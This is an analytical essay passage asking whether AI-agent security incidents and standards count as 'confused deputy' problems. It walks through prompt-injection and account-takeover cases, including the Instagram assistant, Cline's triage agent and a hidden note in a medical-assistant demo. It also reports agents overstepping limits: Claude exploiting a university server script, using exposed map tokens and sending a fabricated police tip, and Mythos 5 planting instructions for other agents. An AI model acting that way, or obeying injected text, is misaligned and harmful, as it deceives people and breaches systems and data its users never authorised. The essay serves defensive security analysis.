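On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that strangers had been taking over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant meant for people who could not log in. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted. The attacker started a password reset on someone else's account, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which the attacker used to set a new password.

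The hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also said they had taken short account names, which allegedly had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Gizmodo describes a notice to Maine's attorney general that says the breach began on 17 April. Meta said 20,225 people were potentially affected. SecurityWeek explains that the true figure could be lower because the rightful owners may have reset some of those passwords themselves.

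SecurityWeek called this a classic confused deputy. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) used the same term because the chatbot could change accounts but did not check that it was talking to the owner. Both seem right, even on the narrow reading, because the permission to change accounts was Meta's and the person making the request had no right to change that account. The attacker asked the chatbot directly, as the employee does in case 2, rather than hiding an instruction in a document.

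The case does show that the narrow reading must define "lacks permission" by what the person is entitled to do. A locked-out owner can't reset the password directly either, which is why Meta built the assistant. If the phrase meant only that the user couldn't do the act at that moment, every successful recovery would involve a confused deputy.

Malwarebytes adds that when Instagram demanded stronger proof of identity, attackers apparently passed the check with deepfake videos of the account owners. Those takeovers are closer to plain impersonation, because the system did check who was asking but mistook the attackers for the owners.

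Meta assigns the fault differently. In *INCIDENT NOTIFICATION* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, it maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. That code should have rejected any email address that did not match the one on the account, but it sent the reset link anyway. Meta has an obvious interest in describing its AI tool as sound, but the planned repair is consistent with its explanation, since Meta said it would fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

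If Meta is right, the deputy was arguably the code that sent the link, and the language model only passed along a request. The incident would still be a confused deputy case, since Tymshare's compiler also did what its programmers had designed it to do.

### Whether the tool or the model is the deputy

The security company Quarkslab makes a similar argument about a medical assistant it built as a demonstration. Patients log in and ask about their health, and the assistant can fetch a medical history by patient number. The tool it used for this didn't check whether the number belonged to the logged-in patient, so when Quarkslab's testers logged in as patient 1 and asked for patient 2's history, they got it.

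They then added a sentence to the developer's instructions telling the model to fetch only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But when they gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden note asking for everything on patient 2, the model complied. Finally, they restored the weaker instructions and changed the tool to compare the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's number. The web page attack then failed because the tool blocked the request.

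The whole demonstration fits the narrow reading, including the part with the hidden note. John Doe was not allowed to see patient 2's history, and the assistant showed it to him. The testers playing John had also supplied the web page, so the note was another way for him to ask. If a stranger had planted the note and John had uploaded the page without knowing about it, patient 2's records would have appeared on John's screen, and the stranger would have gained nothing unless the assistant could also send the records out.

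Quarkslab concludes that the tool is the deputy, and that the injection is only a way to reach it. There are good reasons for this view. The model never accesses the database itself. It produces a patient number, which the tool looks up using the application's access. The tool could also have refused the lookup, because the application already had the logged-in user's identity. Once that information was used, it no longer mattered whether the model had been misled.

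But the argument depends on the user lacking the permission. The same check in Ana's mail tool would pass because she owns the mailbox, and the contract would still go to Mallory. Invariant Labs describes this difficulty when it says that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. Quarkslab calls the confused deputy an authorisation issue, not an AI issue. Each company's conclusion is right for its own demonstration but does not apply to the other's.

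It seems more useful to treat the model and its tools together as the deputy, and then identify which part had enough information to refuse. In the medical assistant, the tool did. In the GitHub case, the tool server had only a valid user's request for some files, and any check that stopped the leak would also have needed access to what the user had asked for.

### The Cline release

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, a widely used coding agent, set up a separate agent running on Claude to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Saoud Rizwan explains in Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) that any GitHub user could file a report and have Claude analyse it, and that Claude could run commands on the machine where it worked. Instructions in a report's title could therefore make Claude run a stranger's code.

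This machine could read Cline's code and edit bug reports but could not publish anything. However, it shared temporary storage with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. If an attacker left altered files there, that program would load them and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He made it public on 9 February in *Clinejection*, warning that it could have let an attacker publish malware to millions of developers. Cline removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown party used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for.

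The altered version was available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that it contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The bug-sorting agent was a confused deputy on the narrow reading. It used the project's access to run commands for people whom the project had invited to use the agent but had never meant to let run commands. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user direct control of the machine. The agent's listed permissions looked modest, but the damage came from its access to the shared storage, which nobody had listed.

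The release program was also a confused deputy, though it contained no language model. It held the publishing credentials, and it trusted files that a less privileged program could replace. This resembles the value attack in Rajani and colleagues' model, where the attacker changes what the deputy reads without communicating with it directly.

Nothing acted as a deputy on 17 February, because whoever had the token published the new version directly, just as a thief with Ana's mail token could send the contract without involving her assistant. The thief probably got the token through the bug-sorting agent, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a batch of test reports on 31 January from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, which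 is decent evidence that somebody was trying this route before Khan's disclosure. So the weakness clearly belongs under the narrow reading, but the theft belongs there only if the thief did get the token through the agent.

### Agents that nobody misdirected

Commentators also applied the term to an earlier incident at Meta, in March 2026. An employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without being told to (Engadget, *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*). The colleague followed the advice, which The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes as inaccurate. For nearly two hours, employees could reach company and user data that they had no right to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level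 and said that nobody had misused user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

This incident fits neither reading of the confused deputy problem, although the networking company Aviatrix connects the two. Nobody was using the agent to get around a missing permission. The colleague had asked a question and was not trying to get at anyone's data, and the employees who gained access had not requested it. The agent overreached when it posted, and a person then made a bad change on its advice.

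Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model filled in and sent a police form about an unsolved homicide. In the tip, the model claimed to remember seeing someone near a street named on the page. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

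Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in, but not submitting forms. The form was open to the public, so Claude used only the permissions any visitor has, and no outsider had directed it. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. Neither reading covers this kind of mistake.

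Claude had a different role in some of the incidents. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. The script had permission to run commands on the server, but Claude did not. If there was a confused deputy, it was the script, and Claude was the outside party using it, though Anthropic does not describe the case in these terms. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly, without a deputy.

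An agent at the UK's AI Security Institute went further that same July. According to Willison's summary of the institute's report, Mythos 5 was running in a security test with its usual safeguards off when it mistook a stranger's software project for part of the exercise. Among other things, it hid instructions in a GitHub bug report for other coding agents to find. The institute says these attempts failed. If a maintainer's agent had obeyed the instructions, it would have been in the position of Ana's assistant, and Mythos 5 in Mallory's.

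### A malicious file without a planted instruction

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran some ordinary code. One file in the archive had the same name as a standard component, so the computer loaded the attacker's file instead. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but Claude Code's automatic permission check blocked that command.

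Willison first presented this as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment" attack, because the damage came from the environment where the agent ran its code.

The reader's point determines whether this was prompt injection, but not whether Claude Code was a confused deputy. The narrow reading excludes this incident because the permissions belonged to the developer using Claude Code, who could have run the same file by hand. Taken literally, the broad reading includes it, because an attacker with no access to the developer's computer ran code there through a program that had access. William Leslie, on the capability mailing list, counted a similar trick with Unix programs as a case of a confused deputy.

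But Claude Code did not act on a request from the attacker. The program that misused the developer's permissions was the attacker's own file, which makes this a Trojan horse in Hardy's sense, much more clearly than Mallory's email is. If we counted every program that is made to run a malicious file as a confused deputy, the term would cover a large share of malware. It seems better to leave this case out of both readings.

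### Verdicts and missing facts

In the table, "user" means whoever gave the agent its task. For the Instagram assistant, the bug-sorting agent and the medical assistant, that person was also the attacker.

| Case | Whose permissions | Who directed the act | Could the user have done it directly? | Known harm | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | The user's | The sender of an email | Yes | None, according to Microsoft | Broad only |
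| GitHub tool server, 2025 | The user's | The author of a bug report | Yes | None outside a demonstration account | Broad only |
| Azure DevOps tool server, 2026 | The developer's | The author of hidden text | Yes | Researchers disclosed a weakness, not an attack | Broad only |
| Instagram assistant, 2026 | Meta's | The person in the chat | No | Up to 20,225 people affected | Narrow and broad |
| Quarkslab's medical assistant | The application's | The logged-in patient | No | None, because the patients were fictional | Narrow and broad |
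| Cline's bug-sorting agent, 2026 | The project's | Anyone who filed a bug report | No | Unwanted software for about eight hours, if the token theft began here | Narrow and broad |
| Meta's forum agent, March 2026 | The agent's access to the forum, then a colleague's own | Nobody outside | Yes, for the forum post | Nearly two hours of improper access to data | Neither |
| Philadelphia police tip, 2026 | None beyond a public form | Nobody | Yes | A false tip that the website filtered out | Neither |
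| Rehberger's archive, 2026 | The developer's | Nobody directed the agent, but the attacker wrote the file | Yes | None reported beyond his tests | Neither, though the broad reading taken literally covers it |

Several facts that would make these verdicts firmer are not public. Meta did not specify in its letter whether the assistant or the faulty code had the authority to change an account, and it did not know what personal information the attackers had seen. Rizwan doesn't say how many people installed the altered version of Cline. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check what access those websites had meant to allow. Invariant Labs doesn't list the permissions on the token in its demonstration, though a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

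No one can work out from these cases how often agents become confused deputies. Invariant Labs and Quarkslab show attacks that worked but do not report how many they tried. Both sell security services, which gives them a commercial reason to publish successful attacks rather than failed ones. Companies sometimes disclose an incident because the law requires it, and the people affected by an incident don't always notice it. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, more than two months after Claude had sent it.

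Failed attacks occasionally get publicity. Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to get it to reveal a secret, which is close to what Mallory does in case 1. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials because of something in an email. The same model did far worse in Anthropic's tests with a graphical interface and no safeguards.

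## How official bodies and standards use the term

A company that discloses a flaw in its agent usually files it under an official category, and customers and auditors then ask for the controls that go with that category. Official bodies disagree about where case 1 belongs. An article from Britain's cyber agency describes attacks like Mallory's as exploiting a confused deputy, while a widely used list of agent risks puts them under a different heading. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol uses "confused deputy" for a flaw that doesn't require an email.

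### Britain's "inherently confusable deputy"

In the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article, David C describes a confused deputy vulnerability as one where an attacker can coerce a system into doing something that benefits the attacker. He says the system typically has more privileges than the attacker. He doesn't compare the system's permissions with its user's, so case 1 qualifies even though Ana has the right to send her own contract.

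He proposes this label to replace "code injection", the category that includes attacks through database commands. In his view, marking passages as data, or training a model to prioritize instructions, only adds a distinction between data and instructions on top of a technology that lacks it. An engineer who thinks of prompt injection as code injection will therefore look for a complete fix that probably doesn't exist.

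David C says that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can't stop a language model from being confusable. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. His contrast seems overstated, because Hardy's solution changed how permission reached the compiler and left the compiler as easy to fool as before. David C's main advice, to constrain the system with ordinary software outside the model, is a similar fix, and he cites the CaMeL paper as an early example. His new point is that the model itself can be confused, in the everyday sense that Miller excluded.

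David C's design advice assumes that an attacker who can reach the model can use any of its tools. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. In case 1, the assistant could no longer send mail as Ana once it had opened Mallory's message. Taken literally, though, the rule would also stop the summary, since Mallory isn't allowed to read the rest of Ana's inbox, and it would stop the assistant from sending Ben the contract in case 3. David C applies the rule more practically, saying that a model that reads email from strangers shouldn't have access to privileged tools. Ana's assistant could then summarise her mail but not send any.

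He also warns against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. He suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may reveal the attack. This advice makes sense if the model is unreliable, whatever the problem is called.

### MITRE's two entries

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. The catalogue has separate entries for the confused deputy and for prompt injection.

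MITRE's *CWE-441* covers a product that receives a request and passes it on without sufficiently preserving the requester's identity, so the product appears to be the source. In one example, a chip's access rules stop untrusted code on its microcontroller from reading stored secrets. The microcontroller instead tells another component, which moves data around the chip, to copy the secrets to a place the microcontroller can read. The copy succeeds because the component makes the request under its own identity. The fix is to send the microcontroller's identity with the request, so that the access rules block it.

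Case 1 fits this entry fairly well. The assistant receives Mallory's message, and the mail server then receives a request that appears to come from Ana's assistant. If the request carried Mallory's identity, the server would refuse it, because she can't send mail from Ana's account. An on-behalf-of token wouldn't help, since it would still identify Ana as the source. The main difference is that the chip component passes on a definite request, while the assistant reads an email and composes its own request. Case 2 fits more easily, because the HR database never receives the identity of the employee who asked for the salaries.

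MITRE also notes that one could call the confused deputy a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. In an SQL injection, for instance, the program already has permission to use the database, and the attacker only gets it to do something unexpected there. If the concept is that broad, we learn little about what went wrong in case 1 by calling it a confused deputy.

MITRE's entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. Mallory's email is outside data, but the assistant fails to distinguish it from a request by Ana, who is a user rather than the developer. The entry does warn that external sources may be malicious. Yet its notes for people filing flaws caution that indirect prompt injection may have a different root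 cause, such as using a third-party source that the developer shouldn't have trusted, which is an odd explanation when the assistant's job is to summarise whatever arrives in an inbox.

MITRE classed prompt injection as a type of command injection (CWE-77) in version 4.19.1 of its catalogue, which was current in January 2026. This classification is close to the comparison David C considers dangerous. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) records an update to the entry's relationships on 30 April 2026, so the classification may have changed.

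The two also differ on remedies. MITRE rates sanitising user-controlled input as highly effective. In its first example, a program asks a chatbot to compare two catalogue entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second entry number. Rejecting anything that isn't a properly formatted number solves this completely, but the same check wouldn't work on messages to Ana, because her correspondents don't write in a fixed format.

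### How companies file their flaws

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-21520, a flaw in the company's tool for building agents. Microsoft published the record on 22 January and rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. An attacker could view sensitive information without logging in and without any action by a user.

Microsoft filed the Copilot Studio flaw under CWE-77, command injection, rather than either of the more specific entries. The record doesn't mention a prompt, but if the flaw was a prompt injection, Microsoft chose the parent of the entry that fits best. The record also doesn't specify whose permissions Copilot Studio used or whether a legitimate user could have read the same data, so it's unclear from the record alone whether the flaw fits the narrow or the broad reading.

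Microsoft's categories vary, too. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, but classifies it as CWE-1287, a failure to check that input is of the right type. The two flaws may have worked differently, but the records are too brief to tell.

Other companies do use the prompt injection entry. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 records that cite it, the latest from November 2026. One of them, in the GCVE vulnerability database, concerns a set of Amazon agent tools in which a crafted prompt could change a setting and so skip the step where a person approves commands. Another GCVE record, from October, describes how a logged-in GitLab user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and trigger commands that the system attributed to other users.

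The GitLab flaw also comes close to MITRE's definition of a confused deputy, because the commands appeared to come from people who hadn't issued them. An estimate of how common confused deputies are among agents would miss this flaw if it were based on a count of CWE-441 records.

### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, and OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example. Case 1 also fits this entry, because Mallory's hidden instruction replaces Ana's goal with Mallory's.

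The confused deputy comes under the third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse. In its summary of the list, the vendor Fidelis Security describes the problem as a low-privilege agent relaying an instruction to a high-privilege agent, which carries it out without checking it. This is the narrow reading applied to pairs of agents, like the Researcher and the Executor that Safin and colleagues tested. Case 2 has the same structure, with an employee in place of the first agent.

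The second entry, Tool Misuse, covers harmful acts within an agent's authorised limits. In Fidelis Security's example, a support bot that should only look up orders can also issue refunds, because its token covers more than the task needs. Ana's token is also broader than its task needs. An auditor could reasonably list case 1 under Goal Hijack for its cause and under Tool Misuse for its effect, without using the term "confused deputy".

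For the third entry, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends authorising each action and using credentials that expire and cover only the task. These measures would also protect Ana, as long as the credential covered only reading and summarising.

### The Model Context Protocol's proxy problem

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term mainly for a flaw in proxy servers, which connect many client programs to an outside service such as a file store. The file store's login system knows the proxy by one fixed ID, regardless of which client is behind it. The attack goes like this:

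1. Ana connects a legitimate client through the proxy and gives her consent. The login system puts a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy's ID.
2. Mallory registers a new client with the proxy and gives her own server as the address for authorisation codes.
3. Mallory sends Ana a link that requests access for the new client, and Ana clicks on it.
4. The login system finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
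5. The proxy sends an authorisation code to Mallory's server. She exchanges it for a token and can then use the file store as Ana.

The attack doesn't require a language model to read anything. It resembles cross-site request forgery, because Ana's browser sends a cookie with a request whose purpose she doesn't know. It also fits MITRE's CWE-441, because the login system can't identify the client behind the proxy's request.

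The guidance requires the proxy to get Ana's consent separately for each client, name the requesting client, and send codes only to the exact address that client registered. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server*, a guide for developers, uses "confused deputy" in the same sense. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated the kind of registration Mallory uses in step 2, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable.

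The guidance also connects the term to "token passthrough", where a server accepts a token meant for a different service and sends it on unchanged. The next service may treat the token as though the server had checked it. Servers must therefore reject any token not issued specifically for them.

Neither fix would affect case 1, because Ana consented to her own assistant and it presented a valid token to the service the token was for.

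### Government guidance in 2026

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), describes a confused deputy as a high-privileged agent that a low-privileged user manipulates into doing something the user couldn't do directly. This is the narrow reading, and the guidance treats prompt injection separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was one of the six agencies, so it had put its name to both readings within five months.

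The guidance doesn't apply its own definition consistently. In its scenario for the confused deputy, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, rather than acting as a low-privileged user, and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. In another scenario, an insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This is almost exactly case 2, but the guidance classes it as a behaviour risk and never calls the agent a confused deputy.

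Among many other controls, the agencies recommend checking the caller's identity, authorising every request at a central point, and limiting an agent's privileges to what its task requires. Checking the insider's identity would have protected the firewall logs. It wouldn't protect Ana's contract, because the assistant really is acting for Ana, but limiting the assistant's privileges to what the summary requires would. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude work on an inbox that contains contracts.

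In the United States, Booth and colleagues' February concept paper for NIST drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it in October with ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining delegation, least privilege, deterministic access decisions, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. That combination could handle both case 1 and case 2, regardless of which is called a confused deputy. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

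An August post from NIST discussed delegation in more detail. According to the Japanese outlet @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned against lending agents a user's own credentials. It also warned against relying on human approval, because people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. As an alternative, NIST described a system in which someone approves a "flight plan" in advance and the agent is stopped if it departs from the plan. If the plan were to summarise Ana's inbox, the system would stop the agent from forwarding a contract.

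NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published a separate document on 16 October about incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" requires an agent to take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. An adversary's instruction counts as an instruction, so Mallory's email in case 1 doesn't cause a control incident, while the assistant's unprompted forwarding in case 4 might be one. The agencies' distinction is much like the one between misdirection and overreach. They also treat the attacker as the party who instructed the agent, as the broad reading does, though they were defining incidents, not confused deputies.

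A security company's co-founder criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the recommended monitoring omits the access tokens and identities through which a deployed agent acts. His second point seems stronger, since Ana would find the forwarded contract in a log of how the assistant used her token. The exclusion matters less than it may appear, because an attack on Ana's data can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

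### Asking for the right control

MITRE defines the term so that people can record root causes consistently, while the protocol's guidance is meant to show developers what to build. Agreement among all the bodies would establish how practitioners use the term, but not whether an injected agent has the same fault as Hardy's compiler.

| Source | What "confused deputy" means | Does it cover case 1? | Main control |
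|---|---|---|---|
| David C | A system that an attacker coerces into serving the attacker, who typically has fewer privileges | Yes | Limits enforced outside the model |
| MITRE | An intermediary that passes on a request without preserving its source | Yes, if composing a new request counts as passing one on | Sending the original source's identity with the request |
| OWASP, as Fidelis Security summarises it | A high-privilege agent that obeys a low-privilege one | No, it is Agent Goal Hijack | Credentials limited to the task and checks on each action |
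| Model Context Protocol | Mainly a proxy that lets a new client reuse consent meant for another | No | Separate consent for each client |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | A high-privileged agent that a low-privileged user manipulates | No, unless Mallory counts as a user | Least privilege and checks on the caller |

Suppose Ana's company requires its software suppliers to prevent confused deputy attacks. A supplier could ask for separate consent for each client, reject tokens meant for other services, and truthfully report that it had followed the protocol's guidance. The assistant would still forward the contract in response to Mallory's email. The company would do better to specify the attack by requiring that no text in the inbox can cause the assistant to send anything when a user asks for a summary.
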